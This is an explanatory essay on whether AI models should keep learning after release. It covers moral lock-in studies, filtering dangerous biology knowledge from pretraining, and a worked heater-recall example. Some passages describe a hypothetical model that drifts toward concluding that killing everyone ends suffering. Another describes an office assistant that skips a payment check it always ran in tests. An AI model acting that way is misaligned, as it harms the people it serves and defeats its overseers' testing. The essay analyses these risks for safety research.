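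The developer also chooses the data in ordinary training, but a model that learns on the job would learn from whatever its work rewards. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares this to people who become less honest about their time because they bill by the hour, or more manipulative because they work in sales. The post suggests that a developer could give the model some extra training in good character each day before it returns to work. The keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?* (2025) raises the related problem that many current evaluation and safety training methods assume a single model that does not change.

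### What a fixed model misses

The Oxford group describes an imaginary assistant called CodeBot that finished training in January. It doesn't know about software libraries released in March, and it still makes the same mistake in a company's code after a hundred corrections. Slides from February 2026 for *What happens after we solve continual learning?* list reasons to want models that learn, including adapting to a changing world, building on earlier learning, and avoiding the cost of retraining from scratch.

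Some of what a fixed model misses is directly relevant to safety. Criminals may invent a new kind of fraud after its cutoff, and the model may help write the messages because they don't resemble the frauds in its training data. A safety limit may become stricter, as the European limit for lead in workers' blood did. The model's own circumstances can also change, which is why Anthropic had to tell Claude in its system prompt about the suspension of Claude Fable 5.

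Safety tests have the same limitation, because the people who write them can draw only on the past. A test written in March can't include a fraud invented in June. Test writers can make up future events, but a model that is confused about the date may treat them as fiction. Researchers have also found that models can internally distinguish events after their training from earlier ones, so their behavior in tests about the past may not carry over to later events. Updating the weights would let a model learn about the new fraud, but the people testing the update would still know only the frauds discovered by then.

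### Can a model preserve the morals of its time?

A model trained on text up to 2026 also learns what people considered right and wrong up to then. If many people ask it for advice for decades, it could slow the kind of moral change that ended legal slavery. *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tried to make this concern testable.

They collected 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022 and trained versions of Llama 3 further on the text of each century. The resulting models stand in for the people of their time. From each model's answers to moral questions, the researchers calculated 19 numbers that describe its values. They then had an AI assistant learn from the nine stand-ins in order and scored it on three tasks:

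- *Follow*: match the values of the current century.
- *Predict*: come close to the values of later centuries.
- *Coevolve*: help people's values progress. Here the assistant's answers also train the stand-in, and the score measures how close the stand-in comes to the values of later centuries.

One method retrains the assistant on the current century's preferences. The others try to forecast future preferences, the simplest by assuming that the last change will continue:

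forecast = 2 × (current preference) − (previous preference)

Suppose the 18th-century stand-in prefers an answer that accepts prison for debt, recorded as −1, and the 19th-century stand-in prefers one that rejects it, recorded as +1. The forecast for the next century is 2 × 1 − (−1) = 3, a strong preference for rejecting it. A more complex forecast also includes whether change is speeding up or slowing down, and extends two centuries ahead.

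The table gives the scores with DPO, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. For methods with two variants, the table shows the higher score.

| Method | Follow (maximum 8) | Predict (maximum 45) | Coevolve (maximum 45) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain on current preferences | 7.03 | 31.68 | 36.65 |
| Continue the last change | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| More complex forecast | 6.68 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

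Forecasting did not beat retraining even on Predict. The more complex forecast scored highest on Coevolve, but retraining with reinforcement learning from human feedback, another common method, scored almost as high at 38.65. The researchers call the results exploratory.

The table lacks the most important comparison for the debate about fixed weights, a model that never updates. The researchers consider methods that ignore time inapplicable to these tasks, but without that baseline we can't tell how much worse a model does if it never updates. The difference might be small on this benchmark, because some basic moral values were similar in the stand-ins for all nine centuries.

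That similarity may partly reflect how the researchers made the stand-ins, because Llama 3 had learned from modern text before they trained it on older writing. When asked about God and the king, the 13th-century model answers that "in many monarchies" people consider the king God's appointee, which sounds more like a modern encyclopedia than someone in the Middle Ages. The texts are also almost entirely in English. The scoring treats closeness to later centuries as progress, although people's values can also get worse. The researchers acknowledge that new moral concepts are a major source of moral change, and extending old trends can't produce them.

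Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, studied what happens when models and people learn from each other. A model learns people's opinions and repeats them to its users, who become more confident in those opinions because they mistake the model for an independent source. The next version of the model then learns from these more confident users.

In their mathematical model, one AI and N − 1 users all estimate an unknown number, and each gets a new, imprecise measurement in every round. The AI gives each user's opinion a weight of λ₁, and each user gives the AI's opinion a weight of λ₂. One trip from the users to the AI and back multiplies the confidence they have borrowed from one another by

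(N − 1) λ₁ λ₂

With 100 users and both weights at 0.11, the product is 1.21, so borrowed confidence grows 6.7-fold in ten trips. With both weights at 0.09, the product is 0.81, and borrowed confidence shrinks to 12 percent. New measurements add confidence at a steady rate, so they outweigh the recycled opinions only if the product is below 1. If it is above 1, the group becomes certain of a wrong number.

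A model that never learns from its users has λ₁ = 0, which breaks the loop. The lock-in hypothesis is therefore mainly an argument against models that learn from their users, and fixed weights would help. But the mathematical model assumes that users keep collecting evidence of their own, and nobody has an instrument for measuring what is right. Developers also eventually replace a fixed model, and the successor's training data may include text by people who used the old one, so the loop can continue more slowly.

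The researchers also ran simulations in which 100 copies of GPT-4.1 Nano played people with opinions on four topics from an online debating forum. Another copy played an expert who read everyone's opinions and summarized them. After 200 rounds on one topic, the group had converged near one end of the range of opinions, and it moved to an extreme on the other three topics too. The opinions spread through the context alone, with no change to the weights, so fixed weights don't prevent this kind of loop if the software keeps feeding users' opinions back to the model. All the participants ran on the same small model, though, so its tendencies may explain some of the agreement.

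Qiu and colleagues analyzed a year of real conversations between 167,062 people and versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, focusing on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. On the main measure, the trend turned downward each of the three times the site switched to a new version. In a separate analysis of the most active users, results on all six measures also pointed downward, but only two were statistically significant.

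The researchers aren't certain why variety dropped. People may use a new version for different things because it may be better at some tasks. Nothing in the data shows that the new versions had learned opinions from users, and what people write to a chatbot is only a rough guide to what they believe. Even if the hypothesis is right, the drops came only when the weights changed.

A model that could revise its own values after release might not improve them. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes how a model could try to resolve conflicts between its goals by adopting a simpler principle. The model might extend its moral concern to animals, which many people would welcome, or it might conclude that killing everyone is the way to end suffering. A model with fixed weights and no memory could reach the same conclusion in one conversation, but it would not carry that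 conclusion into the next.

### Fixed weights in a changing system

Most chatbots can now adapt after release. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways a system can do this. It can use earlier parts of a conversation, save information for later conversations, or change its weights. The first two are already common.

Suppose a company tests an office assistant in March with an empty memory and no access to email. By June, the assistant can send email, runs on a new system prompt and has three months of notes, including one that the finance manager always approves payments under €5,000. It may now skip a check that it carried out in every test, even though its weights have not changed.

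The deployed system still uses the weights that were tested, but other parts of it have changed. A company can't test every possible version in advance. Ten tools that a customer can switch on or off give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, before counting different prompts, search results and memories.

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose letting a system learn through long periods of simulated use, pausing regularly to measure how its behavior has changed. Developers could then use these measurements to train software that predicts when a deployed system is heading toward unsafe behavior. The researchers recognize that this may not work well, because two systems with nearly identical experiences might behave very differently, or a deployed system might develop habits that never appeared in the simulation. Realistic memories are also hard to create, because what an agent writes in its notes in June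 depends on what it did in April and May.

Fixed weights still have an advantage here, because the changes are mostly in text. A developer who has kept a record of the context can reproduce a fault, find the note about payments and delete it. Finding and removing one harmful lesson from billions of weights is much harder. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* considers the risks much more severe when nobody can read what a model has learned and nothing limits how far it can drift from the tested version. But text is also easy to copy, so if several agents share a file of notes, one agent's bad conclusion can reach all of them.

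Lawfare recommends assessing policy proposals with models that learn in mind. A rule requiring safety tests only before release would miss later changes to a model's weights, but it would also miss the office assistant's new memory and tools.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out on purpose

A training cutoff leaves gaps in a model's knowledge by accident. O'Brien and colleagues tested whether a developer could use deliberate gaps as a safeguard. They removed biology text related to biological weapons from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. They measured the gap with a public set of questions on related but harmless knowledge.

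The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4 percent in the final part. A second version used a small language model to identify harmless documents among those flagged in the final part and keep them, so it removed only about 5 percent there.

The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing when the questions didn't list possible answers, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in other subjects. The gap in the models' knowledge also held up well through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject, about 300 million tokens. Safeguards added after pretraining failed more than ten times sooner. The main alternative to filtering is circuit breaking, which disrupts a model's processing of dangerous subjects. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia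 text quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' gap intact.

Leaving out knowledge is therefore more durable than teaching a model not to use it. But the knowledge is missing only from the weights, and the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking helped with this problem, but no combination of safeguards held up in every test.

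A search tool could thus supply the knowledge a model lacks, although someone who can find a dangerous document through a chatbot can often find it without one. O'Brien and colleagues also see a possible benefit for companies that run models on their own servers, which could give vetted researchers a model with access to a library of sensitive documents and give everyone else the same model without it.

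This arrangement depends on the model not remembering what it reads. A model that kept learning could gradually acquire the knowledge its developer had filtered out. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* predicts that filtering will lose much of its value for such models.

The study has other limits. Its models were small and weaker than comparable ones, and multiple-choice questions don't measure whether someone could carry out an attack. O'Brien and colleagues also say that 10,000 steps is not much training in absolute terms, although good data on a dangerous subject may be hard to obtain. Filtering seems less useful against bad behavior that requires no special knowledge, such as writing insults.

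### A dangerous flaw found a month after release

Suppose a company releases a chatbot on March 1, and its training data includes the manual for a popular gas heater. On April 1, the manufacturer announces that the cleaning method in the manual can damage a seal and cause a carbon monoxide leak. Every day, 1,000 people ask the chatbot how to clean this heater, and nothing in their questions indicates that the answer has changed.

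A fixed model with search might look up the question 60 percent of the time and give the new instructions in 90 percent of those cases. It would be wrong 46 percent of the time. If the company adds a warning to the system prompt on the third day, errors might then fall to 2 percent.

A model that learns from the news every night, but does not search, would be wrong throughout the first day. After its first update, it might still give the old instructions 20 percent of the time, because the old manual appears throughout its training data. If the company tests the update for a week before releasing it, everyone gets the old instructions during that week.

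| Response (invented numbers) | Wrong answers in 30 days |
|---|---|
| Fixed model, search only | 30 × 460 = 13,800 |
| Fixed model, search, warning in the prompt from day 3 | 2 × 460 + 28 × 20 = 1,480 |
| Learning model, update used after one night without tests | 1,000 + 29 × 200 = 6,800 |
| Learning model, update used after a week of tests | 7 × 1,000 + 23 × 200 = 11,600 |

The warning works best because it reaches every conversation and doesn't depend on a decision to search. The company should test it too, but it can test one added sentence much faster than new weights, and can delete the sentence if it causes problems. A model that can learn could use the same warning, so the ability to learn adds little when the company knows about the flaw.

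Learning is more valuable for flaws that nobody at the company has noticed. A system prompt can hold some warnings, but not the thousands of facts that change every day. A model that learned from all recall notices could correct its advice about other heaters without anyone writing a warning. A fixed model could do this only when it searched, and with these numbers it would still be wrong nearly half the time.

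The order could also change if the announcement were a hoax and the old cleaning method were safe. A fixed model might repeat the hoax whenever a search returned the page, since models are easily misled by false reports of recent events. It would stop once the page disappeared from the results, but a learning model might keep repeating the hoax. To remove the false claim reliably, the company would have to go back to the weights from before April 1 and lose everything the model had learned since, including any genuine warnings.

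For a public chatbot, fixed weights with search and a quick way to add warnings therefore seem safer for now, mostly because people can read and undo the changes. But this depends on the company continuing to maintain the system. Someone who downloaded the model in March and runs it without search will keep getting the old cleaning instructions.
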